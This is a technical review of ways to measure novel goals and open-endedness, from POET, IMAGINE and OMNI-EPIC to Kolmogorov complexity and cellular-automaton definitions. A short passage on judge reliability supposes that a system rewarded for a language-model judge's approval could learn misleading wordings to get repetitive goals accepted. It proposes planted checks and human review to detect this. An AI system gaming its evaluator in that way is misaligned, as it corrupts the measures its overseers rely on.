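The original POET compared terrains by a few features its designers had chosen, such as roughness and stump height. Enhanced POET compares them by how well different agents do on them. It runs every current and archived agent on each terrain, limits extremely high and low scores, ranks the agents, and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The difference between two terrains is the Euclidean distance between their lists of rescaled ranks.

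For example, suppose there are three agents, and agent C walks with one leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| | Flat ground | Gentle slope | Tall stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 300, 250, 200 | 280, 240, 190 | 120, 90, 180 |
| Rescaled ranks | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 |
| Distance from flat ground | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |

The slope looks different from flat ground, but the agents rank in the same order on both, so it counts as the same challenge. The stumps change the order, so they count as a new challenge. A terrain's novelty is then its average distance from the five nearest recorded terrains, as in novelty search.

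The observer here is the set of agents. The great advantage is that nobody has to list the features that matter. In a group of block-stacking robots, the ranking would probably be the same for "stack eighteen" and "stack nineteen", but a robot with a delicate grip might come first at "balance one on its edge". The measure would then match most people's judgment of which goal was the bigger departure, even though nobody had listed tilt as a feature.

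But with a fixed set of agents, the method can distinguish only a limited number of challenges. Ignoring ties, three agents can finish in six orders and five agents in 120. Once every order has appeared, any further terrain must repeat one, even if it looks very different. The method can keep finding novelty only if new agents keep being added, as they are in POET. It also can't be used with a single agent, because only one order is possible.

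To measure progress over a whole run, Wang and colleagues counted the terrains that met two conditions. When created, a terrain had to be neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far, including archived ones. Some agent also had to solve it eventually. They call this count ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. The first condition excludes terrains that are already too easy for existing agents, and the second excludes impossible ones.

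Wang and colleagues ran each version of POET five times. The original version's median total levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's rose in a nearly straight line and was still rising at 60,000 iterations, a run that took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, which they attribute to harder terrains taking longer to solve. They expect the growth to stop eventually, because there must be a limit to the terrain that a two-legged walker can physically cross.

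The ranking method only partly explains the longer run of discoveries, because the enhanced version could also generate much richer terrain, using small neural networks that can in theory draw any landscape. Wang and colleagues attribute the original version's plateau to its limited set of obstacles. When they changed only the method of comparing terrains, the program produced the same range of challenges as before but needed about 82% more computation. That is still a good result, because the general measure matched one that people had designed for this task. The general measure also made the richer terrain usable, since there was no obvious list of features for comparing arbitrary landscapes.

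In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the later terrains were difficult. They took an early, a middle and a late terrain from each of five runs and tried to train agents on these 15 terrains directly. They also tried training agents gradually, on ground that started flat and rose in small steps to its final height. Both approaches could solve early terrains, but they did significantly worse on the middle and late ones than POET did with the same amount of computation.

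This is good evidence that the program's challenges got harder in a way that mattered, but weaker evidence that they were new, since a challenge can be harder than earlier ones without being new. ANNECS has the same weakness. A robot that kept setting itself the goal of building a taller tower could in principle keep raising its total, as long as each tower was just beyond its ability at first and it later learned to build it.

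### Testing invented goals against goals held back

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) tested whether inventing goals helps an agent learn. The agent, IMAGINE, controls a hand in a flat simulated world. Each scene has three objects, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. The hand can move around, grasp objects, and make living things grow by bringing food or water to animals and water to plants.

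A simulated partner watches the agent and describes what it has done, in sentences such as "grasp red cat". The agent turns these descriptions into goals and learns to judge for itself whether it has achieved each one. The designers' grammar produces 256 achievable goals, but the partner never mentions some of them. The designers chose these unmentioned goals so that every word in them also appears in other sentences the partner uses.

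The agent invents goals by swapping words. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then form "grow green tree", although nobody has told it that trees can grow.

Averaged over ten runs of each kind, agents that invented goals succeeded on 76% of attempts at the held-back goals, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. The improvement disappeared when the agents practised random sequences of words instead, so extra goals alone were not enough.

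The agents' behaviour with plants shows how an agent can learn from a goal it invents. Before inventing goals, an agent asked to grow a plant brought it food or water equally often, as it would for an animal, even though its learned test of success already rewarded only water. The agent then started setting itself the goal of growing plants. The wording of this goal was a simple recombination, but practising it against the test led the agent to bring water more often.

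This benefit depends on how the agent learns. The successful agents process each object separately with the same network, which makes it easier to transfer a skill from one object to another. With a network that processed the whole scene together, the success rate on the held-back goals was 15% with invented goals and 17% without. A measure based only on the goals would not detect this difference.

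Only 45% of the invented goals were achievable, so a goal-discovery curve that counted every invented sentence would consist mostly of goals the agent could never reach. One impossible goal was "grow red lamp". The agents did try to grow furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. A version that invented a larger share of impossible goals still explored more than agents that invented no goals, but it did not do significantly better on the held-back goals.

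In the main test, the observer is the group of designers, who wrote all the goals in advance. "Grow green tree" is new relative to what the agent has heard, but it was already on the designers' list. The test can convincingly show that an agent has gone beyond its instructions, but it can't count a goal the designers hadn't thought of, because it only checks for goals they listed and held back from the agent.

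The researchers partly avoided this limit by also counting interactions outside the 256 goals, such as bringing water to inanimate objects. But they still had to decide in advance which interactions were interesting enough to count.

### Games that people and programs invented

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* started from goals that people invented. The researchers asked participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys to make up a single-player game with a score. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language, so that a computer could check a recording of someone playing and calculate the score.

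Researchers can use the programs to measure how much people reuse structures, such as "an object is moving and nobody is holding it". Counting structures that differ only in their objects as the same, the 98 games contained 126 structures. Five of these made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People also avoided some combinations that the language allows. For example, several games involved stacking blocks or throwing balls, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

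The researchers then built a program to invent more games. It has two parts:

1. A fitness function scores how human-like a game is, using 89 features of its program. The function learned to tell the 98 human games from about 100,000 damaged copies, in which a random part had been replaced.
2. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each bin, searches for games with high fitness. Its 2,000 bins, or cells, depend on features such as how many ball-throwing or block-stacking elements a game has.

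The human games occupied 47 of the 2,000 cells. If a game counts as new when no human game shares its cell, then 1,953 of the program's 2,000 games were new. The observer here is the list of features that defines the cells. The researchers chose those features after looking at the human games.

One hundred other people then rated a sample of games without knowing where each had come from. The sample had 30 human games, the 30 generated games from the same cells, and generated games from cells with no human game. Ratings ran from 1 to 5:

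| Question | Human games | Generated, same cells | Generated, other cells | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable? | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 0.23 |
| Fun to play? | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 | 0.12 |
| Creative? | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 | 0.13 |
| Human-like? | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 | 0.15 |

Agreement is on a scale where 1 means that raters agree perfectly and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce.

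Raters did not distinguish the human games from the generated ones in the same cells. They found the games from other cells, which counted as new, less understandable, less fun and less human-like. But the three groups did not differ significantly in creativity in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual raters and games.

This doesn't show that the cells were wrong, because people rated how creatively a game was designed, and an unfamiliar game can be badly designed. None of the seven questions asked directly whether a game was new. One generated game rewarded players for throwing balls but took away points when the balls landed in the bin, the opposite of what people usually wanted. This rule was clearly unusual, but the researchers reasonably treated it as a fault.

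Games in the same cell can also differ. In one cell, the human game required a tower of particular blocks in a particular order, while the generated game required three blocks all on top of the same taller block. To compare such pairs, the researchers checked which of 382 recordings of people playing satisfied part of each game. They divided the number of recordings that satisfied part of both games by the number that satisfied part of either. If ten recordings fit each game and three fit both, the similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18. The median similarity for the 30 pairs was also about 0.18.

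Two games from the same cell usually rewarded rather different behaviour. Whether the generated game was new depends on whether we compare games by their cells or by the play that satisfies them. The second method has limits too, because the recordings include only what people did in the room. A game that required something nobody had tried would match no recordings, so the method could not tell it apart from an impossible game.

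Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment*, have since applied the same approach to goals people created in a physics game. They treat these programs as a possible explanation of how people can judge how well someone is playing a new game as soon as they hear its rules.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

The next step was to replace people with foundation models. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued that an agent can waste unlimited time on learnable tasks that nobody would find interesting, such as rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. They also argued that formulas for interestingness keep failing because a system that maximises a formula tends to satisfy it in trivial ways. They instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since it has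 been trained on a vast amount of text about what people find interesting or boring.

One experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game had 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, such as collecting wood. They added 90 boring tasks that only changed a number, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. Their system chose tasks for the agent in two stages. It first gave each task a weight based on how quickly the agent's success rate was changing. It then used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to label the remaining tasks as interesting or boring, given a list of those the agent could already do. If GPT-3 labeled a task boring, the system multiplied that task's weight by 0.001.

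The labels can have a large effect on task selection. Suppose the 15 interesting tasks and the 90 boring ones all start with a weight of 1, and the agent is making no progress on the others. The chance of picking an interesting task is 15/105, or 14%. If the model labels every task as the researchers would, the boring tasks' total weight falls to 0.09 and the chance rises to 15/15.09, or 99.4%.

Agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. This supports using a language model to filter out repetitive tasks, such as "stack nineteen" in the blocks example. But the researchers had already decided which tasks were interesting, the boring ones followed a simple pattern, and the prompt included examples of how to choose. The experiment therefore shows that the model could help an agent concentrate on tasks the researchers valued. It is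 only indirect evidence that the model could recognise an interesting task nobody had thought of.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model proposes a task in words, then writes a program that creates the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for stopping. The same world can therefore have different goals. For example, one task might reward a robot for hitting a moving target with a ball, and another might penalise the robot if the ball touches the target.

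Before the robot trains on a task, the system looks up the most similar tasks in its archive and asks a language model whether the new one is interesting in comparison. If the answer is no, the system discards the task. Otherwise the robot tries to learn it, and the system records the success or failure in the archive. The recorded failures help the model propose tasks that suit the robot's abilities.

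The goal space here is enormous, since it contains every task that someone could program in the simulator. That makes the judge more important, because almost any task it accepts will be a program that the archive doesn't already contain. Three features of the design affect what its verdicts mean:

- The judge sees only the archived tasks that the lookup retrieves. If the lookup misses a near-duplicate, the judge has no way to recognise the repetition.
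- The prompt treats novelty, surprise, diversity and worth as parts of being interesting. A rejected task might be familiar, or it might be new but pointless, and the verdict alone doesn't reveal which.
- The system drops a task if its program still doesn't run after five attempts at correcting it. Complicated ideas are likely to fail this test more often, so the archive may underrepresent them.

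Faldor and colleagues sensibly use a second check because evaluating an idea is often easier than producing it. They compare the process to a researcher who reads a few papers, has an idea and then searches the literature. But when the proposer and the judge are both language models trained on similar text, they may miss the same things. A human reviewer with different knowledge would be a more independent check.

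### Measuring movement in a model's picture of the world

ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), a method from 2024, uses a foundation model without prompting it for a judgment. The model turns each picture of a simulated world into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. ASAL compares each picture's embedding with the most similar earlier one and searches for worlds where this similarity is low on average, which means that the world keeps changing in ways the embeddings capture.

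To see how this works, imagine that each embedding is a direction on a circle and that similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Here are two simulated worlds with four pictures each:

| World | Directions of the four pictures | Highest similarity to an earlier picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving | 0°, 60°, 120°, 180° | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternates | 0°, 60°, 0°, 60° | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.83 |

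The first world gets the better score, as we would want, but it can't continue this way for long. Six pictures fill the circle at intervals of 60°, so the seventh must be within 30° of an earlier one and have a similarity of at least 0.87. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and far more room, but for any minimum angle, only a finite number of directions can be at least that far apart. Over an endless run, every world must therefore seem to run out of large changes, even if it still produces things that a person would call new.

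The measure is therefore better suited to comparing worlds over a limited period than to deciding whether a world is open-ended forever. It also measures pictures rather than goals, so it may barely distinguish a robot that stacks four blocks for the sake of the tower from one that stacks them to ring a bell. If the image model is more sensitive to a shadow than to a block's tilt, the shadow will also change the score more.

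### How reliable the judges are

Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness because they have learned from so much human data. This standard is useful only if people's judgements are reasonably consistent, but the ratings of invented games suggest that one person's judgement is a poor guide to another's.

Agreement on creativity was only 0.13. If we treat this figure, roughly, as the correlation between two people's ratings, we can calculate how many raters a reliable average would require. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of n ratings is

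n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

where r is the correlation between two individual raters. For r = 0.13, an average of ten ratings has a reliability of about 0.6, and reaching 0.9 would take about 60 raters per game. The study had about ten.

This also limits how well any model can appear to do. Even a model that perfectly predicted the whole population's average rating would correlate only about 0.36 with one person's ratings (the square root of 0.13), and about 0.77 with the average of ten people's. A correlation of 0.3 with individual raters would therefore be close to the best possible result. Agreement between a model and people means little unless researchers also report how well people agree with one another.

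Agreement between raters may be low because they are careless or unsure, or because they judge consistently but have different reference sets. A new throwing game will seem less original to someone who has played many ball games than to someone who hasn't. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking each person to rate the same game twice, some weeks apart. If each person gives similar ratings both times but people differ from one another, averaging their ratings would hide real differences between observers.

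Another problem with learning from typical human examples is that it can penalize unusual games, as the fitness function in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* seems to have done. Games with higher fitness got higher ratings for being understandable, fun and human-like, but lower ratings for creativity. The highest-scoring games were mostly simple throwing games, which were also the most common kind in the human data.

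Language models may not have the same bias. The fitness function adds up 89 features and learned from 98 human games, while a language model can be instructed to look for something different. Also, among games from cells without a human example, higher fitness wasn't significantly associated with lower creativity. The finding is still a good reason to test a judge on unusual goals separately, because a judge could do well on common goals and still fail on unusual ones, where novelty matters most.

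Even a fairly accurate judge can fill an archive with repetitions, because most proposals may be repetitions. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 goals a month, of which ten are really new by the rule that its designers intended. The judge accepts 80% of the new goals and mistakenly accepts 5% of the others:

| | Proposed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| New goals | 10 | 8 |
| Minor variations | 990 | about 50 |

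Only about 14% of the accepted goals are new. If the system ran out of new goals, the judge would still accept about 50 variations every month. The goal-discovery curve would keep rising in a straight line, and the system would count as open-ended by the test at the start of this section.

Training a system to get the judge's approval would make this worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system can learn to exploit a formula, but it can also learn to exploit their own solution, a language model's verdict. If some wordings make a minor variation sound important, a system rewarded for acceptance will tend to find them, and the error rate would then rise above 5% even though the judge had not changed.

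Researchers can estimate how often the judge mistakes old goals for new ones by planting known repetitions among the proposals. If the judge accepts 10 of 200 reworded old goals as new, its estimated error rate is 5%, and researchers can subtract the expected mistakes from the count of new goals. This works only if the planted goals resemble the repetitions that the system produces. If the system has learned to mislead the judge, the judge will accept the system's repetitions more often than the planted ones. Researchers can get a better estimate by having people check a random sample of accepted goals against an explicit rule, such as whether the reward or the required behaviour differs from that of every archived goal.

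Measuring the variety of goals that language-model agents set for themselves requires the same care. A discovery curve can't rise above the number of activities on the researchers' fixed list for the island agents, or above six in the alchemy game, even if the agents keep setting new kinds of goals. To find out whether the agents had stopped doing so, researchers would have to let the list of categories grow and use the same rule for adding a category to every agent they compared.

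## Attempts at a measure that holds for every observer

Every measure so far has needed someone to choose a descriptor, a component, a loss or a judge. Some researchers have looked for a measure that all observers, or at least all sensible ones, would agree on. Hughes and colleagues think an ideal method called Solomonoff induction might bring reasonable observers into agreement. They don't prove that it would, and testing the idea requires some theory about programs.

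### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. If the blocks robot alternates between stacking and pushing a million times, its log has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A log of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the log itself.

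The length of a program depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. For any two languages A and B that can express every computation, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Any program in B can run in A with an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. Neither interpreter depends on x, so K_A(x) and K_B(x) differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x. This result is called the invariance theorem.

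Although the theorem doesn't require the designer to choose features, the result can still depend on the choice of language, because the constant can be larger than any complexity we want to compare. From any language, we can make a new one in which the program "0" prints "balance one on its edge" and the program "1" followed by p does whatever p did before. The goal now has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of everything else has risen by at most one bit. We could give the robot's entire log a one-bit program in the same way. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement about quantities that grow without limit, but not about which of two goals is more complex.

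K also can't be computed for every x. Abrahão and Zenil (2021) explain in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* that compression can only approach K from above, and that there is no general method for finding how much shorter a description could be. Compressing the robot's log can therefore show that its behaviour is simple, but a failure to compress it doesn't show that the behaviour is complex.

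### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff's 1960 method starts with every program that might be producing the observations. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, discards the programs that the observations contradict, and predicts by taking a weighted vote of the rest.

Suppose the robot has stacked, pushed, stacked and pushed, and only two programs remain. One has 10 bits and alternates forever. The other has 13 bits and alternates for four moves, then always pushes. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives "stack" a probability of 8/9 as the next move. If the robot stacks, the predictor discards the longer program.

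The total error of this predictor is finite for any process that a program can generate. If the robot follows a program of L bits, the predictor gives the robot's whole sequence of moves a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ. That probability is the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that it gave to each move in turn, so

−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₃ − … ≤ L

Each term is the surprise at one move, in bits. If L is 1,000, the robot can make at most 1,000 moves to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less, even if it runs forever. When the process involves chance, a similar limit applies to the average surprise beyond that of someone who knew the true probabilities.

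However, no program can make these predictions exactly. For any computable predictor, we can build a robot that runs a copy of it and always makes the move to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor's surprise is then at least one bit at every step, so its total grows without limit. Yet the robot's program is barely longer than the predictor's, so the ideal predictor's total surprise would be finite. A second real observer could include this robot among its hypotheses and soon predict it perfectly. Real observers can get closer to the ideal by running more programs for longer, but there is no general rule for how long is enough.

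### Long-range prediction by an ideal observer

The finite total applies to an observer who keeps watching, but the 2024 definition fixes the observer's model at time t and applies it to artifacts arbitrarily far ahead. So a finite one-step total doesn't by itself rule out endless novelty.

The first case is a robot with no randomness, whose goals come from a program of L bits. When the predictor is frozen, that program still has at least 2⁻ᴸ of the weight, and it predicts every later goal correctly. The frozen predictor's loss on any later goal is therefore at most L bits. The losses can still meet the novelty condition by rising forever towards a ceiling, as in 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, but the increases must shrink. If a new high counted only when it was at least 0.1 bits above the last one, a 1,000-bit program would allow at most about 10,000 of them.

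The ceiling also falls as the observer sees more before freezing. Programs drop out when they make a mistake, until those that are right forever have more than half of the remaining weight. An observer that freezes after that point and names the most probable goal for each future time will always be right, so its losses are all zero and the robot isn't novel to it.

This depends on the loss, even for an ideal observer. If the observer instead forecasts the average height of each later tower, a tiny doubt about the step size can cause errors that add up to any amount, as the cautious observer's error about the counter did. Using the full set of programs makes this worse, because some short programs print numbers so large that the average forecast is infinite.

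Chance leaves more room for novelty. In the random walk, where the robot moves its target one centimetre left or right on each coin toss, even someone who knows that the coin is fair becomes less certain about more distant targets:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise, in bits | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 7.7 |

These numbers grow forever, so the random walk is endlessly novel to the ideal predictor too. More generally, for any process that a program can generate using coin tosses, the ideal predictor's average surprise at a distant goal is at most the surprise due to chance plus the length of the program. This surprise can therefore grow without limit only if chance accumulates, which is the trivial case the definition failed to exclude.

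If two observers are ideal predictors that use different languages, their losses differ by at most a constant. If one observer's losses grow without limit, so do the other's, and both find the system novel. But if the losses are bounded, this difference can make the observers disagree. Suppose one observer's losses are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, and another's are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, approaching 1. They never differ by more than one bit, yet only the first observer finds the system novel. The invariance theorem doesn't exclude such a case. Learnability has the same problem, because it also depends on comparisons between losses that may be almost equal.

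Under the compression version of the definition, observers do agree about novelty, but for a trivial reason. Only finitely many descriptions are shorter than any given length, so an observer who describes artifacts exactly will keep needing longer descriptions for any system that never stops producing distinct ones. This holds for every such observer, even if the system is a machine that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on.

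### Information that outruns every theory

Abrahão and Zenil accept that novelty depends on what an observer knows, and ask whether a system could eventually exceed the knowledge of every observer. Their observer is a computer with a formal theory, which is a finite list of axioms. During an observation, the system changes the observer, and the observer may change the system. Afterwards, the observer must have enough information to reconstruct the system's recent states to within a fixed error, including any disturbance the observer caused.

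The system's behaviour up to a later time t′ is emergent for that observer if

I(behaviour up to t′ | what the observer has) > c₁ + c₂ + c₃

The left side is the length of the shortest program that can produce the behaviour from what the observer has. The first constant allows for different programming languages and ways of measuring information, the second for errors of observation, and the third for the programs the observer uses to process what it knows. The threshold is therefore high enough that a change of programming language alone can't explain the result.

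The dependence on the observer's theory remains. Abrahão and Zenil prove that if an observer is missing a finite amount of information, a second observer can have that information among its axioms, and the behaviour is then not emergent for the second observer. They call this kind of emergence observer-dependent. They compare it to arithmetic, where a computer that reasons only from the standard Peano axioms can't prove that those axioms are consistent, but a computer with their consistency as an extra axiom proves it immediately.

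Abrahão and Zenil use this result to argue against Mark Bedau, one of the inventors of activity statistics. Bedau had claimed that some large-scale patterns can be derived only by simulating the system, regardless of what anyone knows. They reply that this holds if all observers share one theory, but not if an observer may have any theory, because a theory could already contain what the simulation would have revealed.

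The second definition concerns the long run. A system is asymptotically observer-independently emergent if, for every observer, every time of observation and every choice of the three constants, there is a time after which the inequality always holds. That time can differ between observers. At any moment, the behaviour so far still isn't emergent for some possible observer, so the definition can't establish that a particular goal is new to everyone.

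The observer also needs a clock that keeps running up to t′, as in their proofs. Otherwise, even a system that never moves would qualify, because specifying how long it has stood still takes more and more bits. But given the clock, a system that follows a fixed, computable rule from a known start never qualifies, since an observer could have the rule as an axiom. This excludes a blocks robot with an ordinary deterministic program in a closed room, however inventive it seems.

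The information therefore has to come from somewhere else, and in the first model that Abrahão and Zenil show to qualify, it comes from random mutations. The model, by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, contains one program at a time. A random mutation changes the program, and the new version replaces the old one if it is fitter. After t mutations, the complexity of the program's output is expected to be at least proportional to the cube root of t. An observer with a fixed theory and a clock can account for only about log t bits. Abrahão and Zenil prove that the model meets the definition with probability approaching 1.

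Here is how these quantities grow if we ignore constant factors, with a plain series of coin tosses for comparison:

| Mutations or tosses | Bits the observer can account for | Bits in the evolving program's output | Bits in the coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 20 | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 30 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

The second model is a network of randomly generated programs that send one another their results. On average, a program produces more complex results in the network than it would alone, and this difference increases as the network grows. For any given observer, the probability that the difference exceeds what the observer can account for approaches 1 in sufficiently large networks.

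The last column of the table shows a problem with the definition. Incompressible noise also meets it, and by a much wider margin than the evolving program. Abrahão and Zenil use an incompressible sequence of states to show that some behaviour exceeds any threshold. Their systems are formally deterministic but allow random disturbances from outside, which the evolution model needs.

All observers agree about the coin tosses because none of them can learn anything that would help predict the next toss. The evolving program is more interesting because each version inherits from the last and a mutation survives only if it improves fitness, but the definition doesn't account for either fact. Adding a learnability requirement would exclude the coin tosses but not a random walk, which contains just as much incompressible information.

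The definition is also hard to test. To show that the inequality holds, a researcher would need to prove that no short program produces the behaviour, which compression cannot do.

### What a system could not do alone

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, judge novelty against everything a part of a system could have done in isolation, rather than against what anyone knows.

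They start from the fact that an isolated system with finitely many states and a fixed deterministic rule must repeat itself. If it has n states, it returns to an earlier one within n steps and then goes through the same sequence again. They call this limit the Poincaré recurrence time. To escape it, a system needs some outside influence, so they divide the world into an "organism" and an "environment" and give two definitions:

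- The organism shows unbounded evolution if the sequence of its states, or of the rules it follows, takes longer to repeat than the recurrence time of an equivalent isolated system.
- The organism shows innovation if no equivalent isolated system, from any starting state and under any fixed rule, could produce its sequence of states.

A system is open-ended in their sense if it meets both conditions.

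For example, a block can lie flat, stand on its edge or stand on its end. If a fixed rule decides the next position from the current one, the block repeats within three steps. If someone outside keeps changing the rule, the block can go flat, edge, flat, end, and then start again. This is innovation, because "flat" is followed by "edge" one time and "end" the next, which no fixed rule allows. It is also unbounded evolution, even though the same four steps repeat forever, because "unbounded" here means only "longer than the limit for an isolated system", which is three steps.

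Adams and colleagues tested the definitions on elementary cellular automata. Each is a ring of cells that are 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours' values. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, so a rule is a list of eight outputs and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. An isolated ring of w cells must repeat within 2ʷ steps. The researchers let the organism's rule change over time in three ways:

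- **Self-referring:** for each three-cell pattern in the organism, the rule's output for that pattern flips if the pattern is at least as common in the organism as in the environment.
- **Driven:** the environment has eight cells, and the organism uses them directly as its rule.
- **Random:** each of the rule's eight outputs flips with a probability of 50% at every step.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both definitions. The last column covers the self-referring version with an environment 2.5 times as wide as the organism.

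| Cells in the organism | Driven | Random | Self-referring, equal environment | Self-referring, larger environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.47 | 7.42 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 11.54 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 9.65 |
| 5 | 10.43 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.0052 | 0.03 | 5.82 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.00047 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

With eight cells, the driven and random versions produced no open-ended runs. Adams and colleagues conclude that self-reference is the only one of the three mechanisms that scales, because the same updating method works with an environment of any size. The results support this for very small rings, although the percentages in the last column also fall as the organism grows.

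Innovation was a much weaker test. More than 99% of the driven and random runs passed it. Among the self-referring runs, the share that passed ranged from about 30% to more than 99%. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the organism only with elementary automata, and that fewer runs might count as innovative if they compared it with systems under any fixed rule.

The result still depends on where we draw the boundary. For example, a self-referring organism of seven cells and an environment of the same size have 22 bits in total (7 for the organism's cells, 8 for its rule and 7 for the environment's cells), which change according to one fixed law. Together they are therefore an isolated system that must repeat within 2²² (about 4.2 million) steps, and this system is neither unbounded nor innovative. The organism counts as open-ended only because we consider it separately from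 its environment.

Adams and colleagues use a similar argument to exclude a case they consider trivial. A short stretch of a larger automaton can take longer to repeat than an isolated ring of the same size, but they don't count this as innovation, because it can be explained by the larger automaton, which follows a fixed rule. By the same reasoning, the organism can be explained by the organism and its environment together. To count one case as innovation and not the other, someone has to decide which larger systems are allowed as explanations.

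Abrahão and Zenil classify this kind of innovation as observer-dependent, because an observer with enough information could already know any repeating sequence. That is true of surprise, but the definition is attractive because it doesn't rely on surprise. Once we fix the boundary and the set of isolated systems, whether the organism could have produced the sequence alone doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

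The definition fits goals less well. Suppose we treat the blocks robot as the organism and everything else as its environment. If a visitor types in "balance one on its edge" and the robot obeys, its behaviour could count as innovative because of the outside influence. If the robot arrives at the same goal in a closed room by running its own program, we could call its behaviour innovative only by moving the boundary, for instance by counting the table as part of the environment. Researchers who study agents that set their own goals would usually want to give the second robot more credit.

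### Counting patterns that recur

A more recent proposal looks for behaviour that changes but also settles into patterns for a while. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* introduces a measure called Ω, which a later paper calls "syntactic open-endedness". The researcher divides a run of T steps into episodes in which the system repeats a cycle of states. If episode j lasts dⱼ steps and its cycle has kⱼ different states, then

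Ω(T) = (d₁k₁ + d₂k₂ + …) / T²

Noise that never repeats scores zero because it has no episodes. A system that stays in one cycle forever approaches zero as T grows. Here are four robots watched for 100 steps:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Ω |
|---|---|---|
| Never returns to an earlier state | 0 / 10,000 | 0 |
| Repeats one cycle of 2 states | 100 × 2 / 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Repeats cycles of 2, 5 and 10 states for 20, 40 and 40 steps | (40 + 200 + 400) / 10,000 | 0.064 |
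| Repeats one cycle of 10 states | 100 × 10 / 10,000 | 0.1 |

The last robot scores highest even though it never changes its habit. Over a limited time, a single long cycle can score higher than a series of different cycles. In the paper's tests, two simple cellular automata also scored highly because they returned exactly to earlier states after long periods.

Watching for longer doesn't solve this. If the researcher distinguishes Q states, no cycle can have more than Q of them, and the episodes together last at most T steps. Ω(T) is therefore at most Q/T, which approaches zero as T grows for any system with a fixed, finite list of states. The paper says the limit grows without bound if the number of episodes does, but its formula rules this out when the list is fixed. The paper is more convincing when it presents Ω as a summary of a finite run.

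The main experiments ran networks of 100 on-off switches, each responding to several others, for a million steps. When all the switches updated together, networks that occasionally changed to a different set of rules scored highest at low and medium levels of connection. When the wiring was more uneven and a random group of switches updated at each step, the same mechanism scored close to zero at every level. A mechanism's ranking therefore depends on how the rest of the network works.

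The measure applies to many kinds of system, but someone must first describe the system. The paper acknowledges that Ω depends on the choice of variables, boundary and timescale, and on which states count as the same.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) interprets syntactic open-endedness more ambitiously, as a sign that a system's space of states or rules is expanding. The original paper doesn't support that reading. It says that Ω, as implemented there with a fixed list of states, can't by itself capture a change in which variables matter.

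López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a measure that comes closer to holding for every observer. It counts how often a system acquires a new link between something it senses and something it does. A link counts only if it is new to the system's repertoire, appears reliably in repeated trials, depends on changes that the system itself maintains, and expands or reorganises what the system can do while the system remains viable. A blocks robot that began to sense tilt and adjust its grip in response might meet these conditions, whereas one that only built taller towers would not. But researchers would first have to decide where the robot ends, what is in its repertoire and what counts as viable for it. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask them to state these choices and report how much the result changes under other choices.

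## Is a genuinely new goal always new to someone?

Even the measures meant to hold for every observer depended on someone's choice, such as where a robot ends or which language to write programs in. Perhaps researchers just haven't found the right measure yet. But a short argument suggests that no measure could avoid such a choice:

1. To call a goal new is to say that it differs from everything in some reference set.
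2. Whether two goals differ depends on a rule for when goals count as the same.
3. Nothing in the goals themselves singles out one reference set and one rule.

So a goal is new only relative to a choice of reference set and rule.

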